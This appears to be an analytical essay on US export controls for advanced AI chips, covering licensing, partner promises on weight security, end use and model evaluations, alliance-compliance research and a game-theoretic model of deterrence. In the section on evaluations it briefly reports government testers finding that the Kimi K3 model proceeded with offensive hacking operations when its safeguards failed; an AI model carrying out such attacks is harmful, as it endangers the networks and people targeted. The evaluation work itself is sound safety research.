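# Conditioning Access to Advanced Compute on Partner Safety Commitments

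## Advanced chips, who controls them and what partners are asked to promise

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models, and most of it comes from specialized chips in large data centers. Very few countries can design or make the best of these chips. A state that controls the supply can therefore practice conditionality, which means requiring buyers to promise certain things and withholding the chips if they refuse. The alternative is inducement, where the supplier sets no explicit terms and hopes that goodwill will bring cooperation later. In such an unequal partnership, the stronger state is the patron and the dependent one is the client, a word that implies no judgment of the client's government.

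The United States is the main country granting others access to advanced chips. The best-known recipient is the United Arab Emirates, which first received chips under strict conditions and then gained wider access in July 2026. Governments selling arms and nuclear technology have long faced the question of whether a partner will keep its promises after delivery. For chips, the answer depends a good deal on how the trade works.

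### Why the chips matter and why Washington controls them

An AI chip performs many simple multiplications in parallel. To train a large model, a developer splits the calculation across thousands of chips, which must be close together on a fast network because they constantly exchange intermediate results. A university with a few dozen chips can do useful research but cannot train a frontier model. The chips that run a finished model don't need to be as close together, but their number still matters because each additional chip can serve more users or run more copies of an AI agent. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect national power to depend on both the quality of a country's AI systems and the number of chips available to run them.

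The usual unit for counting compute is the H100, an older chip from the American company Nvidia. The world's stock exceeded 15 million H100 equivalents in January 2026 and drew more than ten gigawatts of power, roughly twice New York City's consumption, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Epoch AI's own estimate was around 20 million by May, according to its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

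American companies design most of these chips, Nvidia above all, followed by Google, Amazon and AMD, but the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. Shimabukuro (2026), in a commentary written with an AI model's help, puts TSMC's share of the advanced manufacturing that such chips need at more than 90%. A chip can therefore go from a factory in Taiwan to a data center in the Gulf without entering the United States.

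American law can apply even to chips made abroad. The Export Administration Regulations, the US rules for exports with both civilian and military uses, include a "foreign direct product" provision, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*. A foreign-made chip can fall under American jurisdiction if it is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or if the factory depends on an essential piece of equipment, including test machines, that is such a product. Practically every advanced chip factory uses American design software and machines, so almost all advanced chips meet this condition. The chip must also belong to a listed class of advanced hardware and be bound for a destination that the rule covers. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) notes that a new rule of November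 2026 kept the provision's worldwide reach for advanced computing chips.

Foreign foundries (factories that make chips to other companies' designs) obey Washington because defying it would put their supply of machines, spare parts and software at risk. American control is therefore strong, but it depends on factories in Taiwan, which China claims. Hendrycks and colleagues compare chips to uranium, which let the states that secured it set rules for everyone else. The comparison is useful but limited, because chips, unlike uranium, become obsolete in a few years.

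### One export, from application to delivery

A chip under American jurisdiction needs an export license, the government permission to ship a controlled item abroad, only for certain destinations and users. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, requires licenses for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, because officials see a higher risk there of diversion, the transfer of chips or their use to a party the license does not allow. For example, an American vendor would need a license to ship 5,000 chips to a Brazilian-owned data center near São Paulo. If an American cloud company owned the data center, the vendor would only have to meet reporting requirements.

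The vendor applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs the system, under the procedure in the bureau's *Part 750*. Within nine days of registering the application, the bureau approves it, returns it, announces that it intends to deny it, or refers it to other departments, chiefly Defense, Energy and State. Those departments have 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial, and a department that doesn't respond in that time is treated as having no objection. Disagreements go up through three interagency committees and can reach the president. The whole process is limited to 90 calendar days, but several things pause the count, and most of the bargaining can happen during those pauses.

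The clock on a license application stops during a pre-license check, in which officials verify that the buyer exists, is reliable and has told the truth. If the Brazilian government blocked the check, the refusal would weigh in the decision on the application. The clock also stops for a government-to-government assurance, in which the State Department asks the buyer's government to vouch for how the chips will be used. The State Department can request one where the Bureau would otherwise reject the application. Time spent negotiating conditions with the vendor and, through the vendor, with the foreign parties doesn't count either. The resulting license covers only the items, uses and parties named in the application, normally for four years. A false statement in the application voids the license from the day of issue.

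Enforcement is uneven. The vendor is responsible for meeting the license terms and can be taken to court in the United States. The data center's owner may have to acknowledge the conditions in writing, and if it breaks them, the Bureau of Industry and Security can put it on a blacklist, the Entity List. The Brazilian government has at most signed an assurance. American inspectors cannot compel it to do anything, so the United States can only threaten its future supply. Under the November rule, if a country tolerates evasion, Bureau officials will consider import restrictions, new license requirements and a lower standing for that country in the export control system.

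Officials can revoke a license without notice, and can order a shipment unloaded or sent back while it is in transit. Once the chips are running in São Paulo, revocation does not switch them off. The client's installed stock does lose relative value quickly, however. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* calculates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. A client that bought 1% of one quarter's world supply and then lost access would, a year later, hold the equivalent of 0.4% of a quarter's supply. The patron therefore keeps its leverage over any client that wants to stay near the frontier, but has much less over one content with the chips it has.

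Part 750 also frees exporters and foreign buyers from the conditions they accepted on earlier shipments once that type of chip no longer needs a license for the destination. The chips stay under American jurisdiction, so the general ban on passing them to forbidden users still applies. But conditions about guards, network security or model tests lapse if they existed only in the license. A patron that lifts the license requirement to reward a good client therefore releases that client from its promises about chips it already has, unless a separate agreement between the governments repeats them.

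### Model security, end use and evaluations

Three kinds of promise bear directly on the safety of AI.

Model security means protecting a model's weights from theft or alteration. The weights are the learned numbers that make up the model, and whoever copies them has the model permanently. A client keeps this promise if, for example, its data center stores an American company's weights only in encrypted form, lets no single employee export them, and tells the company about an attempted break-in the same day. It breaks the promise if an administrator copies the weights to a ministry's own servers. Carelessness can do as much damage as bad faith, since a foreign intelligence service can steal the same file through an unpatched machine. American law briefly controlled weights directly. The 2025 diffusion rule, which officials never enforced, covered models trained with 10^26 operations or more,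 according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Morrison Foerster lists the classification for model weights among the parts that the November 2026 rule removed. A promise about weights therefore has to be a condition of getting something else, such as chips, or come through a special order or contract.

An end-use promise covers what the chips do and who uses them. The second part has become the harder one, because a company in Shenzhen can rent chips in São Paulo over the network, which is called remote access. The November rule requires a license for advanced chips going to any data center in the world that will supply a significant amount of computing to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo, or whose ultimate parent is in one. Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance", a measure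 that multiplies a chip's peak speed by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. That is about 570 chips at 21,000 units each, the ceiling American rules set for chips that may be licensed to China. The threshold applies to a single site or to linked sites together, and commercial recommender systems, such as those behind online shops, are exempt.

Suppose a startup in São Paulo, owned by a parent company in Shenzhen, asks to rent 1,000 such chips. The data center keeps its promise by tracing the startup's ownership to the parent company and getting a license before connecting the customer. Booking the order through a reseller without checking who owns the startup would break the promise. The duty continues after the chips are delivered. A data center that begins to serve such customers years later needs a license then, whether or not its owner took part in the original purchase.

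An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do and how safely it behaves. The promise is to let qualified outsiders evaluate the real model early enough for the results to matter. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how, in July 2026, British and American government institutes compared the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with that of leading closed models. They ran the closed models with safeguards disabled to measure their full ability, which would be very hard to do without the developers' help. A developer in a client state therefore keeps the promise if it gives testers its model at full strength, with safeguards disabled, and waits for their findings before releasing it.

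Hendrycks and colleagues similarly divide the field into compute security (knowing where chips are and stopping smuggling), information security (protecting weights) and AI security (preventing malicious use). AI security is broader than evaluation because it also includes fixing the safeguard failures that tests can reveal, as the Kimi K3 test did when the model went ahead with offensive operations.

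### Demands that have little to do with safety

Real deals mix these promises with others. The clearest example is US policy on chips for China itself, which no one would call a client. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) stopped presuming denial and began to judge applications case by case for chips below certain performance ceilings, such as Nvidia's H200. Its conditions include a safety measure, checks on customers who might provide remote access, as well as a requirement to serve American buyers first and a 50% cap on volume. Loveless's *BIS Opens Door for Nvidia H200 & AMD MI325X Exports to China* also describes a price for access, a 25% share of the revenue for the US government. Morgan Lewis's *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) records a parallel increase in tariffs on chips of the same performance.

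One way to sort such terms is by what happens if the buyer breaks them. If a Gulf fund fails to invest the billions it pledged in American data centers, American officials will be angry, but no model becomes easier to steal. Terms about China are harder to sort because American rules define the forbidden user mainly by where it is headquartered rather than by what it does. A promise to keep Chinese companies off the chips is at least an end-use promise, while a promise to sell shares in Chinese companies or to vote with Washington is political alignment. A promise to remove Chinese equipment from a data center's network could reasonably count as both.

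American officials also say they have mixed aims. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026; "super intelligence" is the administration's current term for AI) commits the United States both to spreading American technology around the world and to keeping it from misuse. These aims conflict whenever a valuable customer is careless with the technology. A patron that gains money and market share from every sale loses both by cutting a client off, and the client can work this out.

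### What a client could use instead

A client's willingness to accept terms depends on its alternatives. In November 2024, the Washington Institute's *Semiconductors, AI, and the Gulf* raised the concern that an overprotective American policy would push Gulf states into the markets of America's adversaries. At the end of 2026, the threat of turning to those markets is credible for some purposes and fairly weak for others.

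Chinese chipmakers have gained a large share of their home market. Nvidia's share of China's market for data-center AI chips fell to 34% in the first half of 2026, with Huawei at 28%, according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, reports that Chinese suppliers together have passed half the market, while Nvidia keeps its lead in the most demanding work. But this is a small amount of compute by world standards. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei's chips provide roughly 25 times less total computing power than Nvidia's, because Huawei trails in both performance per chip and number of chips. They think Huawei is unlikely to catch up by 2030, since export controls limit what it most needs to grow. Because Huawei's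 supply is limited and demand in China is high, a client that turned to it for a frontier-scale data center could wait a long time, though Huawei may be good enough for a modest one that only runs finished models.

A client that designs its chips at home still depends on the American system, because it needs a foundry. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gave foundries and chip packagers new duties to check what they make and for whom. They must presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled AI chip if its designer lacks approved status, and the November 2026 rule left designers in countries that face license requirements with fewer ways to rebut that presumption.

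Renting compute abroad avoids the need for an import license but makes a partner more dependent on foreign providers. According to Epoch AI, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the United States and China together hold about 90% of the computing power behind frontier systems. A partner that rents also has no installed chips to keep using if the provider ends the service, which it can do within hours.

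That leaves open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Nobody can recall a downloaded copy, which became more attractive after June 2026, when an American license order led Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models worldwide. Kimi K3, released the following month, is an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. In the British and American test, it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a corporate network, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so six or seven times. It is weaker than those models but still capable enough that a government might want it. Woodward and Rogoyski judge the open-weight option both more capable and more politically exposed than people commonly assume. A country that adopts an open-weight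 model also still needs hardware to run it. Serving a whole country with a 2.8-trillion-parameter model takes a lot of hardware, which for most clients is still American.

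## What alliance research has found about demands and compliance

Political scientists have studied many partnerships in which a weak government depended on a strong state, mostly during wars in which the strong state kept that government alive. The weak government often ignored much of what its patron asked. Some patrons did get their way, mainly because they could credibly threaten to stop helping, and their generosity had little effect. These partnerships looked as lopsided as one in which a client needs American hardware even to run a free model, so such a client may also resist American terms even though it seems to have little choice but to follow them.

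### Conditions and goodwill in three Cold War partnerships

The most direct comparison of conditionality with inducement is Walter Ladwig's book *The Forgotten Front* (2017). Ladwig studied three governments that the United States helped against left-wing insurgents: the Philippines (1946–54), South Vietnam (1955–63) and El Salvador (1979–91). A review of the book, also titled *The forgotten front* (Fair, 2019), explains that he chose them because all three depended on American support to survive, were considered strategically important by Washington, and resisted its advice. Differences in outcome should therefore come largely from how American officials used the aid. In the archives, Ladwig found 26 episodes in which a government opposed an American demand, and he traced how American officials responded and whether the government gave in.

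Byers (2018), in another review titled *The Forgotten Front*, reports that governments gave in almost every time officials made aid conditional, and never when officials relied on inducement. The governments had good reason to dislike the demands. American advisers typically wanted a more professional chain of command and an end to patronage, but a president in Saigon or San Salvador held on to power partly by giving posts to loyal people. Such a president could be grateful for the aid and still refuse a reform that made a coup easier.

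El Salvador provides the best evidence, because American policy changed several times during a single war. Ladwig describes the sequence in an interview, Good Authority's *The U.S. needs a new approach to counterinsurgency* (2016). The Carter administration used conditions to push for elections, with some success. The Reagan administration switched to inducement, believing it should not threaten allies or berate them in public, but by 1983 it had to accept that this wasn't working. At the end of that year, Vice President George H. W. Bush went to San Salvador in secret with an ultimatum that aid would end without certain reforms. Political reform followed, and in 1984 the country elected a president. Washington then dropped most of the conditions, reform stopped and political violence returned. American officials went back to conditions around 1990, after the murder of six Jesuit priests,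 their housekeeper and her daughter, and the Salvadoran government then negotiated with the insurgents.

The Salvadoran government complied with the conditions for about as long as they were in place. The success of 1984 had apparently not changed what the army and the landowners wanted.

Ladwig also explains why a patron can lose leverage by publicly pledging support. The American counterinsurgency manual of 2006 told officers to keep reaffirming their commitment to the local government. But a government that has heard the American president call its survival a vital interest is unlikely to believe a threat to cut off its aid.

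The 26 episodes are weaker evidence than their near-perfect record suggests. The United States used only conditions in the Philippines and tried them just twice in Vietnam, so comparing those two countries cannot separate the strategy's effect from other differences between them. The remaining evidence comes from El Salvador. Ucko (2017), in *Article Review 69*, counts sixteen episodes in Ladwig's article *Influencing Clients in Counterinsurgency*, which covers that war alone, and only three of them involve inducement. The sixteen are also not independent, since a threat that Washington failed to carry out made the next one less believable. American officials disagreed about whether the Salvadorans had complied, and in the last years of the war they put conditions on military aid while economic aid continued. Ucko still expects a larger sample to give the same result, and finds that result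 close to self-evident. The direction of the finding is probably right, but its size is more doubtful, since officials presumably made threats mainly when they were prepared to carry them out.

Vague conditions do little to change a partner's behavior. Ladwig says Congress tied about 10% of military aid to Pakistan to American goals in 2009, which was too little to matter. In 2011 it put conditions on all non-humanitarian aid, but in terms so broad that officials could always find some progress to report. He recommends setting deadlines for outcomes that both sides can measure easily. A promise to have no customers with a Chinese parent company comes much closer to that standard than a promise to use chips "responsibly", which would fail it.

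### 460 requests to local allies

Barbara Elias, a political scientist at Bowdoin College, went through thousands of American, Soviet and Indian government documents for her dissertation, *The Critical Ally*, and identified 460 specific requests that an intervening power made to the government it was fighting for. The requests come from five wars: the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, the Soviet war in Afghanistan, and India's intervention in Sri Lanka. Local governments met about a third of the requests, met another third in part and left the rest undone.

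Elias later extended the comparison to nine wars in her book *Why Allies Rebel*, and its *Conclusion* reports the same thirds (Elias, 2020). The four added wars (Vietnam in Cambodia, Egypt in Yemen, Cuba in Angola and Syria in Lebanon) deserve less weight. As Elias explains in the chapter *Methodology*, for those four she had to rely on secondary histories or on outside observers such as American intelligence agencies, and all 460 coded requests come from the original five wars.

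These rates are far below the ones Ladwig found under conditionality. But Ladwig looked at confrontations over reforms that officials thought critical, while Elias included the day-to-day business of an alliance.

The middle third matters a great deal for chips because the value of partial compliance depends on what the partner promised. A data center that properly screens 90% of its customers prevents most of the diversion it could, but securing 90% of the ways to reach a model's weights may achieve very little, since a thief needs only one copy.

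Elias explains the pattern by asking whether the client also wants the policy and whether the patron could carry it out alone. Suppose the patron asks the local army to guard a highway. If both governments want a safe road and the patron's troops could guard it, the client has a reason to leave the job to them. If only the local army can guard it, the client must act or go without a safe road. A client that dislikes a request can easily refuse when the patron needs its participation, as with passing a law. When the patron can go ahead alone, the client does better to join in and keep some control over the result. Spatafora, in a short review of the book, calls this last case the only one in which the patron has significant leverage. An acute threat from the enemy also makes clients more cooperative.

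Shared interests don't guarantee cooperation. In *Local Partners Are Not Proxies*, published by the Irregular Warfare Initiative, Elias reports that local partners sometimes defied requests they agreed with, hoping the United States would do the work itself.

She also found that compliance had little effect on who won the war. Patrons sometimes gave bad advice, and the more capable governments, such as Sri Lanka's, could both fight well and refuse demands. In an example Ucko gives from El Salvador, American aid officials pushed the government into austerity measures in 1984. The measures brought thousands of people into the streets, and the economy barely grew for the rest of the decade. By Ladwig's measure, this was a success for conditionality. The security measures a patron demands can also turn out to be the wrong ones, even when its partner fully complies.

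### Reverse leverage

A patron that cannot replace its client has trouble threatening it. Political scientists call the power this gives the client "reverse leverage." In the wars Elias studied, the patron needed things that money couldn't buy, such as local knowledge, legitimacy and a government that could eventually take over. Fair notes the odd consequence that governments seem most stubborn when they depend completely on American aid, probably because they believe Washington cannot let them fall.

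Sullivan, Tessman and Li (2011), in *US Military Aid and Recipient State Cooperation*, looked for this pattern statistically. They compared American military aid between 1990 and 2004 with recipients' cooperation, which they measured using events data, or coded records of how governments act toward one another. Aid may change a government's behavior, but the United States may also send more aid to governments that behave badly, so the researchers estimated both relationships together. They controlled for how similar the two governments' preferences were. They also used selection models, which first estimate how likely a country is to receive aid at all and then correct the estimated effect of aid for that likelihood.

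More military aid led to less cooperation, with limited exceptions such as Georgia, which sent 2,000 soldiers to Iraq after a large increase in aid. Scholars Strategy Network's *Is Military Aid an Effective Tool for U.S. Foreign Policy?*, a summary of the study, adds that recipients cooperated less than governments that got no military aid. Washington often increased aid after a client became less cooperative and reduced it after a client became more cooperative. A client that understood this would conclude that cooperating could reduce its aid.

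The study measures general friendliness toward the United States, so it cannot show whether clients kept particular promises. Formally attaching conditions to more of the aid evidently would not have been enough to make it work, because *Foreign Aid and Policy Concessions* (2026) describes the same negative relationship for conditional military aid. It explains that relationship by treating counterterrorism assistance as a form of insurance.

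Dalton (2016), in *Smart Conditions*, turns reverse leverage into a rule of thumb by asking how vulnerable each side is. The donor is vulnerable if a quarrel would endanger its other strategic interests in the country, and the recipient is vulnerable if it relies on the aid and cannot get it elsewhere.

| Case | Donor's vulnerability | Recipient's vulnerability | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
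| United States and Egypt, 2011–13 | High | Low | Conditions failed and repression grew |
| United States and El Salvador, 1980–92 | High | High | Mixed; a decisive change came only near the end |
| United States and Rwanda, 2012 | Low | Low | The aid cut alone did not change behavior |
| United Kingdom and Sierra Leone, 2007 | Low | High | The ruling party accepted its election defeat |

Britain's freeze on support to Sierra Leone worked because foreign donors paid for 80% of the country's budget and Britain had few strategic interests there. The United States cut $200,000 in support to Rwanda, which had a military budget of about $80 million. Rwanda's president cared more about delayed international loans and public condemnation than about the American cut.

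Egypt is the relevant example for rich and strategically useful clients. After the military overthrew President Morsi in 2013, the Obama administration withheld tank kits, fighter jets, missiles and helicopters, and made their release conditional on progress toward elected civilian government. But Washington also wanted Egypt's help against militants and feared for its peace treaty with Israel. Congress exempted Egypt alone from the law that cuts off aid after a coup. Egyptian officials publicized their meetings with Russia, although decades of investment in American equipment made a real switch to Russian weapons unlikely. The administration released the weapons in 2015, while the repression continued. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), Egypt has received more than $50 billion in American military grants, yet it refused President Biden's request to take in refugees from Gaza.

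Dalton calls leverage the rough sum of the patron's and client's vulnerabilities, but Egypt and Sierra Leone each combine one high and one low value and had opposite outcomes. Leverage behaves more like a difference, increasing with the client's need and decreasing with the patron's. The table has only one case for each combination, so it can illustrate the rule but not test it. El Salvador also fits less neatly than Dalton suggests. She credits the final change partly to the end of the Cold War, which made the United States less worried about communism there. But Bush's 1983 ultimatum got results when that worry was near its height. A vulnerable patron can apparently still win concessions if the client is desperate and believes the threat.

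The same problem affects international lenders. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends in installments and suspends a program when the borrower misses its targets. Randall Stone, in *The Political Economy of IMF Lending in Africa* (2004), found that the Fund punished African borrowers for shorter periods if they had influence with its powerful member governments, measured by indicators such as American aid and United Nations voting. The Fund's staff could write strict conditions, but those governments had a large say in enforcement. An export control office is in a similar position if its political superiors want the client's investment or its air bases.

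### The threat to walk away

Patrons can also choose what kind of support to give, and this affects what they can later threaten. Yarhi-Milo, Lanoszka and Cooper (2016), in *To arm or to ally?*, argue that great powers choose whether to provide weapons, an alliance or both by judging how far they share the client's security interests and whether the client could hold off its main enemy without their help. An alliance is a promise about a future war. Breaking it makes it harder for the patron to negotiate other alliances, and keeping it may drag the patron into a war it doesn't want. Weapons cost the patron something immediately but commit it to less, and it can adjust the amount and type from year to year. In 2015 the 32 American treaty allies received only 2% of US military financing, while five countries without a treaty received more than 90%.

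Supplying chips is more like supplying weapons than forming an alliance, because the patron can adjust the amount and makes no commitment about what it would do in a war. Yarhi-Milo and colleagues identify two ways arms deliveries can reduce the patron's freedom. The client may learn enough from advanced weapons to need the patron less later, and regular deliveries under a long-term arrangement create expectations that make the arrangement harder to reverse. A chip quota lasting several years would also be harder to reverse, which would reassure the client but weaken the patron's threat to stop supply.

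Ladwig's work suggests that patrons should reassure their clients less. Blankenship (2018), in *Promises under Pressure*, explains why they often reassure them anyway. A patron that casts doubt on its support gains bargaining power but also gives the ally a reason to look for alternatives. Blankenship collected American statements and other signs of reassurance between 1950 and 2010, using automated text analysis, and studied West Germany, Japan, South Korea and Britain in the 1960s and 1970s. American officials saw reassurance as a way to keep allies from seeking nuclear weapons or better relations with Moscow. (South Korea and Taiwan, which both started nuclear programs and stopped them under American threats, show that such threats can also end the search for alternatives.)

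Yet the United States did get its allies to contribute more to the common defense, above all West Germany and South Korea, which were the most geographically exposed. It also did well in the early 1970s, when the aftermath of Vietnam made allies doubt its reliability. Blankenship concludes that a patron can partly escape the dilemma by making reassurance conditional, promising support if the ally contributes and making a believable threat if it doesn't.

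The apparent disagreement with Ladwig arises mostly because the clients had different alternatives. His three governments were fighting left-wing insurgents during the Cold War and could hardly have turned to Moscow. Selber (2017), in *Hope and Hype*, observes that the Philippine government had only one patron, whereas Pakistan could turn to China, and Afghan officials refused by one coalition member asked others until one agreed. After 2011, when the United States put conditions on military aid, Bahrain bought munitions and vehicles from Brazil, China and Turkey, as Dalton recounts. Conditionality seems to work best on clients with no other source of support.

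### Were the promises easy to keep?

Formal treaty allies have a better reputation for keeping their word than the clients Elias studied, though the numbers depend heavily on how researchers count. An early study by Alan Sabrosky found that allies honored their commitments in only 27% of wars. In *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* (2000), Brett Ashley Leeds, Andrew Long and Sara McLaughlin Mitchell counted only the wars that triggered a treaty's specific obligations, and found that allies kept their promises about 75% of the time between 1816 and 1944. Molly Berkemeier and Matthew Fuhrmann, in *Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war* (2018), extended the period to 2003 and found a rate of about 50%, with a sharp fall after 1945. Wars are also an unrepresentative sample, because an enemy is more likely to attack a state whose allies it expects to stay out of the war.

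Even an accurate figure of 75% would not show what the promises accomplished. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom raised this objection in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). Compliance data have a selection problem because governments choose which agreements to sign, and they prefer ones that require little more than they would have done anyway. If a town sets its speed limit at 200 kilometers an hour, nearly every driver will obey it, but the limit won't have changed how they drive. Downs and his colleagues proposed judging an agreement by its depth, meaning how far it makes a state depart from what it would otherwise have done. States can gain more by cheating on deeper agreements, so those agreements should need stronger enforcement.

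They were arguing against Abram and Antonia Chayes, who had claimed in *On Compliance* (1993) that most violations come from unclear wording, lack of capacity or the time needed to make changes, and that help usually does more good than punishment. Elias's dissertation fits part of this view, since it lists the host government's capacity among five factors that influence compliance.

Other replies tried to measure the effect of signing. Beth Simmons studied countries that accepted an IMF obligation not to restrict payments for ordinary international trade, and found that they mostly honored it. Jana von Stein replied in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005) that much of the apparent effect came from differences that already existed between countries that signed and those that didn't. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins then compared signatories with similar countries that had not signed, and still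 found that the commitment changed behavior. The objection is therefore a reason to trust raw compliance rates less, but it doesn't show that promises have no effect.

All 26 of Ladwig's episodes began with a government that opposed the demand, so those governments would not have carried out the reforms anyway, at least not at that moment. But American officials chose when to insist, and they may have chosen the moments when the client was weakest.

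Some promises in a chip deal are easier to keep than others. A data center that hosts an American company's model will guard the weights fairly well even if no government tells it to, because the company would otherwise take its business elsewhere. Turning away a Chinese customer who pays well is harder, because it means losing significant revenue. Letting foreign testers examine a national model before its release is also hard, because it requires a government to give up some independence, which it values too.

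### How far the findings apply to chips

A patron saves money by cutting aid but loses revenue by stopping a sale, which adds a source of reverse leverage that Ladwig's clients lacked. Most American weapons transfers are already commercial. Brookings' *Why do US presidents like military assistance?* gives American arms sales in fiscal year 2023 as $62 billion through the government and $157 billion directly from manufacturers, against less than $8 billion in military aid. Yarhi-Milo and colleagues found only weak evidence that commercial motives drive arms transfers and alliances, but such motives are explicit with chips, where the American government takes a 25% share of revenue from sales to China.

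The chip demands should be easier to accept than land reform or a purge of the officer corps, which could bring down a government. A rule about data center customers, for example, would almost never carry that risk. The wartime compliance rates are therefore probably too pessimistic for most chip commitments. Model evaluations may be an exception if a security agency uses the model.

Analogy is a weaker guide to whether clients can switch suppliers. Stimson Center's *If we don’t sell it, someone else will* (2023) lists what makes arms buyers dependent, including the number of other producers, the need for spare parts and maintenance, and the cost of adapting forces to a new system. Chip buyers have fewer alternatives than most arms buyers, since no other country can match American supply at scale. To switch, they would also have to adapt software written for Nvidia's chips. But a fighter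 jet is soon grounded without spare parts, while installed chips keep working, so a supply cutoff would take effect more slowly with chips.

The Stimson Center also sees a contradiction in the common warning that a refused buyer will go elsewhere, because if buyers could switch that easily, selling to them would bring no influence. Its researchers expect narrow conditions to drive away fewer buyers than broad ones.

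Most of the evidence is American and much of it comes from the Cold War, but the basic difficulty has outlasted that period. *The United States in Central America in the Twenty-First Century* (Giedraitytė, 2025) describes inconsistent American policies and limited influence over El Salvador and three neighbors long after the Soviet Union disappeared.

A promise should last when keeping it pays the client better than breaking it, and the research suggests where to look for that in the cases:

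- Clients will keep specific promises with deadlines more often than general ones, and compliance will weaken after the patron relaxes the terms, as it did in El Salvador after 1984.
- The more the patron wants a client's money, territory or diplomatic help, the more lightly it will punish violations. In the extreme case it will increase supply after a violation.
- Open threats will lead clients to look for other suppliers even while they comply. Clients that find one will then concede less.
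- Nearly all clients will keep the promises that cost them little, such as guarding a foreign company's model. Differences between clients will appear in promises that cost them customers or independence.
- Where American companies run the data centers themselves, reluctant clients will cooperate in order to keep some control, and clients that share American aims will leave much of the work to the Americans.

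## When keeping a promise pays better than breaking it

A client that has promised to guard its chips can break the promise in any year, and its patron can respond each time. Game theorists study such situations as repeated games, in which the same players meet many times and remember what happened. The approach suits deals between governments because usually no court can enforce them. The game below uses invented numbers to illustrate which quantities matter and how they combine.

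### A condition for compliance

Suppose the client gets a benefit v each year from continued access to chips. Complying costs it c a year in guards, audits and lost customers. If it cheats, it saves c and gains g, such as the fees of a forbidden customer. The patron detects the cheating with probability p and, if it does, ends access permanently with probability q. After a cut-off, the client still gets w a year from its installed chips and from other suppliers. The discount factor d, a number between 0 and 1, expresses how much the client cares about the future. With d = 0.9, a benefit of 100 next year is worth 90 today, and the same benefit in two years is worth 81.

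A client that complies earns v − c every year. From next year onward, that income is worth d(v − c) + d²(v − c) + d³(v − c) + … = d·(v − c)/(1 − d). If the client is cut off, it earns w a year instead, which is worth d·w/(1 − d) by the same sum. A cut-off client therefore loses d·(v − c − w)/(1 − d).

Cheating this year brings in v + g, whereas complying brings in v − c, so the immediate advantage of cheating is c + g. Against that, the client runs a risk p·q of the cut-off. It complies if the expected loss is at least as large as the immediate advantage:

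d·p·q·(v − c − w)/(1 − d) ≥ c + g

This compares compliance with cheating for a single year, which is enough because in this kind of game a client that cannot profit from one violation cannot profit from a series of them.

Now let v = 100, c = 10 and g = 15, so that cheating brings an immediate advantage of 25.

| Discount factor (d) | Yearly benefit after a cut-off (w) | Total cost of a cut-off | Lowest p·q that deters cheating |
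|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 40 | 450 | about 0.06 |
| 0.9 | 80 | 90 | about 0.28 |
| 0.7 | 40 | 117 | about 0.21 |
| 0.7 | 80 | 23 | none is high enough |

If the client is patient and has poor alternatives, the patron need only catch one violation in four and punish one in four of those it catches. If the value of the alternatives, w, doubles to 80, a patron that catches half of all violations must punish more than half of those it catches. The minimum chance of punishment needed to deter cheating rises fivefold because the client's benefit from complying rather than being cut off shrinks from 50 a year to 10. In the last row, the client is also impatient. Its loss from being cut off forever is then worth 23 in today's terms, less than the 25 it gains by cheating, so it cheats even if detection and punishment are certain.

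Permanent cut-offs are rare because patrons are often reluctant to punish at all, and suspensions deter much less. With d = 0.9 and w = 40, replacing a permanent cut-off with a two-year suspension raises the required p·q from 0.06 to 0.29. With w = 80, even a guaranteed three-year suspension fails to deter the client, which would lose slightly less than 25.

Whether a client keeps a promise also depends on how much it would gain by breaking it. Renting chips to a forbidden customer brings in money gradually, but a single theft of model weights could be worth a great deal at once. If copying a frontier model were worth 450 to the client rather than 15, no threat in the table would deter it. Physical and technical protection is probably more important than threats for enforcing promises about weights.

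### Leverage before and after delivery

Economists call it a hold-up problem when one party makes an investment that is hard to take back and the other, who now has what it wanted, can refuse to pay or demand better terms. Pitchford and Snyder (2004), in *A solution to the hold-up problem involving gradual investment*, start from an extreme version in which a seller invests first, the buyer keeps all the benefit, and no contract is enforceable. The buyer then has no reason to pay, and the seller foresees this and invests nothing, although both would have gained from the trade.

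In a chip deal the client normally pays for the hardware, so the patron's money is fairly safe. After delivery, the client still owes good behavior. In the example, a client with no chips yet and weak outside suppliers might have w = 20, and a p·q of 0.04 would be enough to make it keep its promise. If the patron fulfills its side of the deal by delivering a large stock, w might rise to 80 and the necessary p·q to 0.28, seven times as high.

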